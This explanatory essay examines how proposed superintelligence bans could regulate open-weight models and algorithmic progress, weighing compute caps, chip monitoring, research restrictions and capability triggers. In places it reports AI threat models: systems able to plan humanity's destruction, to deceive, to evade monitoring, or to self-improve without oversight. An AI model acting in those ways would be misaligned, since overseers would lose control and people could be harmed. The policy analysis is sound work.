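# How a Superintelligence Prohibition Could Handle Open-Weight Releases and Algorithmic Progress

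## What a superintelligence prohibition has to regulate

A superintelligence prohibition is a law or treaty that forbids building artificial intelligence far beyond human cognitive performance across most or all domains. The idea became a prominent public demand on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. Its preamble describes the target as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

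More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities signed the letter at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The number of signatories soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The coalition is unusually broad, but its members had to agree only on a goal. The letter does not set a limit on computing or address models that people can already download.

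Drafters later took up those details in a model treaty and a US bill. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction risk from AI, drafted the treaty, which MIRI's *Summary* dates to November 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

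### Training, weights and release

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions.

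In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the model further, either on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning), so that it follows instructions or works through problems in steps. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, which normally leaves the weights unchanged.

These stages can differ greatly in how much computing they take. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an unusually full account of how it made DeepSeek-V3, a model it released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) puts the total at 2.788 million chip-hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million, a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, or under 0.2 percent. Developers have since moved a larger share of their computing into reinforcement learning, so such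 a small share for post-training is no longer typical. Even so, anyone who starts from finished weights skips the part that takes the most computing.

DeepSeek also put the weights online. This is an open-weight release, which means anyone can download the file, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. People who have the file can run the model on their own chips and post-train it for their own purposes, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that instead keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can refuse a customer or shut the service down.

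### Four possible triggers

A prohibition that took effect only once somebody had built a superintelligence would come too late. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make this case for the MIRI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A model's abilities emerge from training, and researchers have no reliable way to predict when dangerous ones will appear. Once a model can do catastrophic harm through inference alone, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures.

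The point about inference matters even if one doubts the more dramatic scenarios. Controlling inference means supervising one company when only that company holds the dangerous weights, but once the weights are public, it means supervising everyone who owns enough hardware to run them.

A ban therefore needs a trigger, a fact that makes the rule apply and that officials can check before the forbidden system exists. Proposals use four triggers: training compute, chips, the developer's identity, and measured capability.

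Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Large runs take more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have to plan for training compute before they start, because it determines how many chips they need and for how long. Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

Regulators already use training compute as a threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, with an exception for specialised systems such as weather forecasters. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the European Commission preferred a single number that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities. Crossing the European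 threshold only brings legal duties. A ban would need a far more accurate threshold, because one set too low would forbid harmless systems and one set too high would permit what the law exists to stop.

Chips are physical, which makes them easier to find than a computation. MIRI points out that the supply chain is narrow, since NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A rule can apply to any cluster above a certain size, usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which is about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, or roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. A chip rule mostly serves to enforce a compute rule, because inspectors who know where the large clusters are and what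 their owners run on them can tell whether a forbidden training run is under way.

A developer trigger depends on who is doing the work. The law might name companies, cover every firm above some level of revenue or research spending, or require a licence. Companies have offices, payrolls and accounts, so officials can find them without understanding neural networks. But the trigger would miss a person or small firm outside the definition who downloads somebody else's model and improves it.

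A ban is meant to limit capability. Testers would look for warning signs well short of superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill lists some, including the ability to deceive humans or to help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Unlike a compute count, a capability test gives the same result for equally capable models, however little compute their training used. But testers need a model to test. Developers can reduce the risk by testing at intervals during training and stopping at the first bad sign, though by then some version of the weights exists and could be copied or stolen.

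### How to count training compute

For the language models in common use, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another, but it is close enough for comparing a run with a legal threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, the same figure as the Commission's.

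DeepSeek-V3 needs one more step. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its parameters fall into many groups and that each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and only the active ones do arithmetic. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation runs:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

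A regulator who mistakenly used DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count would estimate its training compute at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eighteen times too high. An error like this could determine whether a prohibition covers a model. The MIRI draft would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, while the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. DeepSeek-V3 is above the first threshold and below the second, but the mistaken estimate would put it above both.

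Regulators can also estimate compute without knowing the model's design, by multiplying the hours of chip time by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that speed the developer achieves. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines provide for both this hardware-based method and the architecture-based one. In their hardware example, a run of 370,000 hours on H100 chips comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that the chips worked at about half their peak speed.

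Inspectors can check the two methods against each other. If DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 operations over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is roughly a third of the chip's peak in the standard 16-bit number format, which is believable for a large run. A developer that declared a tenth of its true compute would have to explain why its chips had apparently been nearly idle for two months. This cross-check is a large part of why compute is appealing as a trigger, but it works only if inspectors have access to the chip records.

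### Effective compute and the two difficulties

All of this arithmetic concerns physical operations. What a developer gets for them depends on the quality of its methods and data, and these keep improving. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they express its result as effective compute:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a base year, in which it equals one. If methods become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP yields about what a run of 10^25 would have yielded in the base year. A compute cap limits only physical compute. To hold effective compute constant, the authorities would have to divide the cap by the efficiency gain and repeat this as methods improve, which requires someone to measure the gain. The gain is hard to measure cleanly because a new method can help a great deal on one task or at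 one scale of training and very little on another.

The formula also leaves out inference. A model can often give better answers if it spends more computation on each question, and none of that computation counts as training. Scher and colleagues treat this as an early sign that their proposal, which mainly limits large training runs, could become less reliable if governments delay.

Two difficulties follow for any ban that has to coexist with open publication, and the DeepSeek-V3 release illustrates both.

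Anyone who downloads published weights gets the result of past compute without crossing a compute threshold themselves. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is the product of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about $5.3 million of chip time at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. A ban has to specify whether those operations count when someone post-trains the downloaded model. A rule that counts only the new run would register very little compute, but one that counts the model's whole history would put every hobbyist who fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 for a weekend over a 10^24 limit before they started.

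Published methods reduce the compute that the next developer needs. DeepSeek described its techniques in enough detail for competitors to learn from them, and these techniques weaken different regulatory triggers. Its mixture-of-experts design weakens a compute threshold because it gets more capability out of each operation. Its use of 8-bit arithmetic and its scheme for keeping chips busy while they exchange data weaken a limit on cluster size, because they let the same chips perform more operations in a day, though they don't reduce the number of operations needed.

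Sixteen H100 chips are the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. By a rough calculation, they would need about thirteen years at half their peak speed to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, so nobody would attempt it. With methods ten times as efficient, which the owner could learn from published research, the same chips could produce a comparable model in about sixteen months.

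Advocates and critics of a ban have drawn three broad conclusions from this. Some would cap compute and restrict research together, so that developers stop finding ways to do more with the compute they are allowed. Others would base the ban on capabilities or on developers and rely less on compute. A third group thinks no such ban can hold and that openness and better defences would be wiser. The groups disagree about how quickly efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold, whether a compute cap also slows the research behind those gains, and whether anyone can contain weights after release. They also disagree about whether governments can restrain publication, as some have tried to do in cryptography and in gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties.

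## The case for capping compute and restricting research together

Two years before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed outlawing AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, expected both thresholds to need lowering as algorithms improved, and proposed that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. Nothing in the treaty restricts the research that produces better algorithms. Miotti has since founded the campaign group ControlAI and made the case for a ban again in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

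If the compute limit keeps falling, it will eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Their model agreement, drafted at MIRI for the United States and China to lead, uses the same 10^24 limit but also bans the research that would make that limit obsolete.

Developers can increase effective compute by improving their methods or by running today's methods on bigger clusters, so governments that restrict only one leave the other open. The two restrictions also help enforce each other. A secret group with a new training method still needs a large cluster to get the most out of it, and inspectors monitor large clusters. If the research ban holds, it keeps small, unmonitored clusters from becoming dangerous.

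### Limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

Any training run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between the two limits, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute to the coalition's technical body before starting. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying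 abilities.

Runs in this middle band could use only techniques on a whitelist. Of the training rules, this one deals most directly with open publication. Suppose a laboratory outside the coalition posts a method online that halves the cost of training. Anyone could read it, but nobody could legally use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had added it to the whitelist. The whitelist would not apply to smaller runs.

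The drafters deliberately set the upper limit low to leave a margin for algorithmic progress before and after the agreement took effect. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art when they chose the number, exceeds it. They use compute as a stand-in for capabilities, which they would have preferred to limit directly. People could keep using existing models, but a separate, lower cap would apply to further training.

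The rules on chips make it possible to check compliance with the rules on training. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to their declared destination, so that nobody could secretly build up a second stock.

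The 16-chip limit fits the training limits, since the drafters estimate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But inspectors would probably struggle to find clusters that small. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on sales records and self-reporting by owners to cover clusters just over the limit.

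### Who can move the limits

Because efficiency changes, the limits must be quick to change too. The head of the technical body could immediately alter the compute thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would last thirty days and then need the Executive Council's approval. The Council would decide by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China.

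Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it can also block attempts to tighten them. If either government withholds its approval, an emergency tightening lapses after thirty days and the old threshold returns. An unchanged threshold becomes less restrictive as methods improve, so a government that wanted a weaker agreement could get one by withholding approval.

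An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It had less of this problem because it gave such decisions to a majority of a 15-member council. A council of two is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it is poorly suited to setting a limit that has to be changed repeatedly.

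### What research the agreement restricts

Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required
- methods of training across scattered computers that would let developers avoid monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
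- advances in the manufacture of AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would sort this work into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Banned research would have to stop, and member states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. A scientist who came across a banned technique by accident would report it through a secure government channel. Scher and colleagues cite as one precedent the American rule that makes nuclear weapons information secret as soon as somebody thinks of it.

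The agreement allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. The drafters hope the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it must be "somewhat broad within AI".

That hope depends on separating research on specific applications from research that advances general-purpose models, which is hard to do. A technique that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model on a tenth of the hardware may do the same for a general-purpose model. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, and a reviewer could have allowed it as work on a specific application.

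The drafters have already narrowed the research restrictions once. The If Anyone Builds It version restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that raised their capability or made AI cheaper to develop, deploy or use. It also restricted all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. The November 2025 text added the qualifiers "significantly" and "dramatically", and it does not restrict application-specific work in any kind of AI.

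The narrower wording would spare a good deal of science, but it would miss modest improvements that add up to much of the progress in AI. Twelve methods that each save 10 percent of training compute, for example, would together cut the requirement by about 72 percent. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train, which is a much wider rule than the one in the article. Governments that adopted the text would have to choose between the two rules.

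In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that laboratories doing legal work similar to banned research could register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. Registration would mainly prevent accidents. It would also make excuses harder, since a researcher who did banned work would either have official approval or have clearly bypassed the process. But Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and reviewers would have to predict them.

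### How many people would have to be watched

Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, explain the rules and punish violations. Internationally, the agreement proposes interviewing people who used to do restricted research, monitoring where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. It also suggests rewards. AI researchers might need something like the International Science and Technology Center, which in the 1990s paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

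Whether restricting research is practical depends on how many people it would cover. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in publications on six leading models and got 2,708. They raised this to an estimate of about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, since companies such as Anthropic and xAI don't publish comparable lists. They think the group critical to frontier development is much smaller, probably in the hundreds.

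They also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and several million to tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. An agency could plausibly get to know 5,000 people. Monitoring the jobs of 70,000 would be much more intrusive, and monitoring millions would amount to general surveillance.

The smallest figures cover the people who build frontier models now, using billions of dollars of equipment. They are less useful for predicting who might find the next important method, since a graduate student or an engineer in another field could do it. The case that monitoring is manageable is therefore good for large, organised projects but much weaker for individual discoveries.

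### Three reasons for restricting research

Scher and colleagues estimate that steady algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year. A later MIRI post suggests that the fall may be far faster for developers who are catching up. If the trend continued, the size of cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink at the same rate.

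But the trend comes from years in which researchers had more and more compute for experiments, so a cap alone might slow it. Scher gives evidence on both sides. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett, one of the agreement's drafters, found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. However, practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so finding the good ones takes bigger clusters.

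This supports a weaker form of the premise, that a cap would probably slow the steady gains but not stop them. Enforcement is also a problem, because about half of the innovations could have come from clusters that inspectors would not visit. Eight chips are half the number that the agreement lets anyone own without monitoring, and the experiments behind those innovations took around 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which a developer must report a run.

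The ban could still be useful if most but not all people obeyed it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If efficiency normally triples each year and progress is proportional to effort, a tenfold gain that now takes about two years would take 21 years at a tenth of the effort and about 210 years at a hundredth. These figures are only illustrative, as Scher calls the guess speculative and those who carried on might include some of the best researchers, backed by a government. The difference between 1 and 10 percent matters because MIRI thinks the halt could last decades.

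The second reason is that algorithmic progress can jump suddenly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry most about a similar advance in the use of inference or fine-tuning, because it might arrive with little warning and make models people already have much more capable.

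One famous example doesn't show how often such jumps happen. There is also evidence that a cap would weaken some of them. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. Researchers confined to small runs might overlook such an innovation or get little from it. An advance that worked just as well on a small scale would be more dangerous, and the technical body might not notice it. The body would test models from permitted runs for unexpected improvement, but legal runs above 10^22 FLOP use only listed techniques, so those tests would not reveal a secret method.

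Finally, somebody might develop powerful AI without today's deep learning, perhaps using far less compute. The main evidence that this is possible is that people learn from much less data than current models do. This shows there is room for better algorithms, though not that anyone is close to finding them. Limits on chips would help very little against such a method, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not be robust to it. A research ban is therefore more necessary here than for the other two reasons, but it is also harder to enforce, because the work might take only a few researchers with common hardware, whom inspectors would have little chance of finding.

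### The risk of authoritarian rule

The agreement would let officials decide who may train a large model. They could also read the code and track where AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom. On the present course, they expect a private company to build it with little public oversight, which might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that shared international control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

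Their comparison assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners. MIRI mainly argues that developers are not on course to build one, and if MIRI is right, nobody ends up in control. The reply is therefore most persuasive to readers who worry less about extinction than MIRI does and more about a company or government seizing power. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has little reason to accept the new powers.

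The safeguards also conflict with verification. Article IX protects the confidentiality of sensitive information about individuals as far as possible, but Article X obliges the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. The same two governments would conduct the interviews. A researcher's home country could have someone in the room, but that might not reassure a Chinese dissident or a scientist from a small country.

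The drafters did remove one intrusive measure from the If Anyone Builds It version, which would have monitored researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment. Scher warns that governments could use verification to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Scher thinks whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, but some other methods would need extremely careful design.

### States outside the agreement

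A ban that covered only its member countries would leave others free to continue, a problem MIRI takes seriously. Researchers might move to a country that had not joined, or a member might secretly send its forbidden work there. Scientists there could also keep improving algorithms until a modest number of chips was enough to build superintelligence.

MIRI's proposed agreement relies mainly on controlling hardware. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, outsiders would find it almost impossible to make advanced AI chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Member states would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere in the world, and those who emigrated to do so would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing, while those that stayed out would face import bans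 on their AI services and then sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would permit cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities where people are trying to build superintelligence.

These measures would make a large project outside the coalition slow and easy to notice. MIRI argues that a state with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the coalition's advantage in compute. That argument is reasonable for methods that researchers have to test at scale, but less convincing for the unfamiliar kinds of AI that need little compute, which MIRI gives as a reason for the research ban.

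The nuclear comparison is not entirely comforting either. MIRI wants at least as many countries to participate as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. That record may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues maintain that building even one superintelligence would be comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

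In "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that no country would want to race ahead if it understood the danger, and notes that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, and a ban on superintelligence has to prevent it from being built, because restraint afterwards would come too late.

### Secret research and the cost of delay

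Scher (2025), one of the agreement's drafters, called verification of the research ban a big question mark and described the list of methods as "a kitchen sink approach" in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given three months before the agreement was published. American and Chinese officials would each need to know whether the other country's scientists were secretly working on a government project. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but are much less confident that they would notice a small one.

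The 2026 follow-up, an attempt to fill this gap, catalogues 28 possible mechanisms. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective against secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In declared laboratories, software could scan code for forbidden work and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also check training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, to stop a secret group from borrowing a large cluster to exploit its discovery.

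None of this solves what Scher calls the most difficult challenge, a secret data centre. The agreement allows members to request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. The drafters modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected state no right of refusal, although no country has ever requested an inspection of this kind under it. But under the agreement, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto a visit to their own territory. The two governments most able to cheat would therefore have to rely largely on spying on each other.

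Delay makes all of this harder. Chips spread to more owners, and governments that expect inspections have time to hide some of their chips. Most importantly, AI systems take over more of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence just by being run. Their claim that the agreement would work "if implemented today" depended partly on that judgment.

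By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Interviews and employment records would then reveal much less, because a secret project would no longer need many scientists. It would need unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. If a developer had already released such a model openly, the project would only have to obtain the chips.

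## The case for a ban keyed to capabilities or to developers

The MIRI agreement limits computing and research because Scher and colleagues think nobody could safely test for superintelligence. Other drafters would ban the dangerous capability itself, or regulate the few organisations that can afford to develop it. They would use compute only as a first filter to decide which systems officials should examine.

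A ban keyed to capabilities doesn't need revising every time someone publishes a better training method, but it does need a test that officials can run and a court will accept. A ban keyed to developers needs a definition that includes everyone the ban is meant to cover.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) would permanently ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. Stan describes the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second as one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second definition could apply to a system that was poor at most human work but extremely good at hacking and biology.

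The bill would also ban systems that show earlier warning signs, called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call mentions deception, help with weapons, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the listed traits, and internal use by a company would count as deployment.

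Compute matters mainly for the temporary part of the bill. Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more would stop at once and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. A hostile Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the staff.

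Individuals who broke the rules could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer could be guilty of building a forbidden system without intending to build one.

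The sponsors present the bill as holding companies to their own promises. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), quotes Meta's commitment to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems outgrew their safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. All three tied the promise to what a system could do and how well the company could control it, so a capability trigger is already familiar to the industry. But a company that judges its own models can interpret the condition in its own favor, and the sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise.

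The Associated Press report in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) gave the bill long odds, and it lapses when the congressional term ends in January 2027. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The definition of recursive self-improvement would matter even more in that bill, and Reason notes that the full bill uses the term once without defining it.

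### Models that "can easily be modified"

The sponsors described their target differently three weeks before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that already had the forbidden abilities and those that "can easily be modified" to have them. It set the threshold at abilities that "match or exceed" human ones in a wide range of work, a lower standard than beating humans in most domains. Both advocates and critics of the bill could argue that existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks.

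The words about modification matter most for open weights. Since anyone can keep training a published model, the legal question is what a competent stranger could turn it into. A developer would have to attempt the obvious modifications itself, such as removing the model's refusals of dangerous requests or training it further on computer hacking, and measure the result. It could not defend itself by showing that the model refused such requests on the day of release.

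The word "easily" would be difficult to apply. DeepSeek's post-training of DeepSeek-V3 cost only about $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, but it took a skilled team and well-chosen data. The law would have to specify whether "easily" means easily for that team or for a student following published instructions. A model that nobody could easily modify at its release might also become easy to modify a year later, if another laboratory published a better method of reinforcement learning, and by then the model's publisher could not withdraw the copies.

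A sensible court would probably judge the publisher by what it knew, or chose to ignore, at the time of release. The drafters could remove the doubt by stating in the text that the time of release is what counts and by specifying a budget for the modification, say $1 million of computing. A fixed budget has the same weakness as a compute threshold, since better methods make each dollar go further, but developers would at least know what to test.

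Stan and ABC News describe the introduced bill as covering systems that exceed human abilities, and neither mentions ease of modification. If the sponsors dropped the language on ease of modification, a developer could publish a model just short of the forbidden level and leave others to modify it to reach that level. Anyone who did so would be breaking the law, but officials would have to watch thousands of possible offenders instead of one publisher.

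The ban on possession would partly fill this gap. It would make it illegal to keep a copy of a model with a precursor trait, whoever trained it and wherever. But it would also cover every American who had downloaded the file, most of whom would have no idea what the model could do under expert testing. Under the September summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do that with a company that holds the only copies, but with a published model it would first have to find everyone who has one.

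### The argument for measuring what models can do

Some of the best evidence for capability triggers comes from a discussion between companies about voluntary limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so lower is better. It tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, because it reflects improvements in methods and data.

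*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss has three drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing how they organise training or format the test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain ability.

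Kaplan's figures illustrate the first drawback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The later reasoning model o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable of the two.

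A limit based on training compute or pre-training loss could also miss changes to a published model. Someone can download the model and add reinforcement learning, which may use little compute and doesn't change the pre-training loss, but can change the model's abilities a lot. Only a test of the finished system would detect the difference.

Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share such data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which is close to the first precursor on the Sanders–Casar list. None of this is a proposal for a legal ban, but the measures would be as useful to a regulator as to a company.

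### Nobody can test a model before training it

The main objection is that testers can find a capability only after some version of the weights has it. That may be acceptable for a private model, because the developer can stop, secure the weights and report the finding. If the developer publishes the weights before testers find the capability, the test has little practical effect.

Supporters can answer that the precursor list is meant to take effect well below superintelligence, so a trait found late would still be found in time. They can also point out that the bill requires plans before development, which a regulator could use to estimate what a training run would produce. Kaplan's remark about forecasting supports this second answer for pre-training, but much less for reinforcement learning, which produced the surprises of the last two years.

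Setting the triggers low is also a problem, because existing models may already have the traits. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories already use. That seems to be a correct reading of the bill's wording. Deception is an even clearer case, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. Yet Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The drafters would have to state how much of each trait a system needs before the ban applies.

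Measuring how much AI accelerates research is hard even with good access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that progress at Anthropic on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential methods from other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

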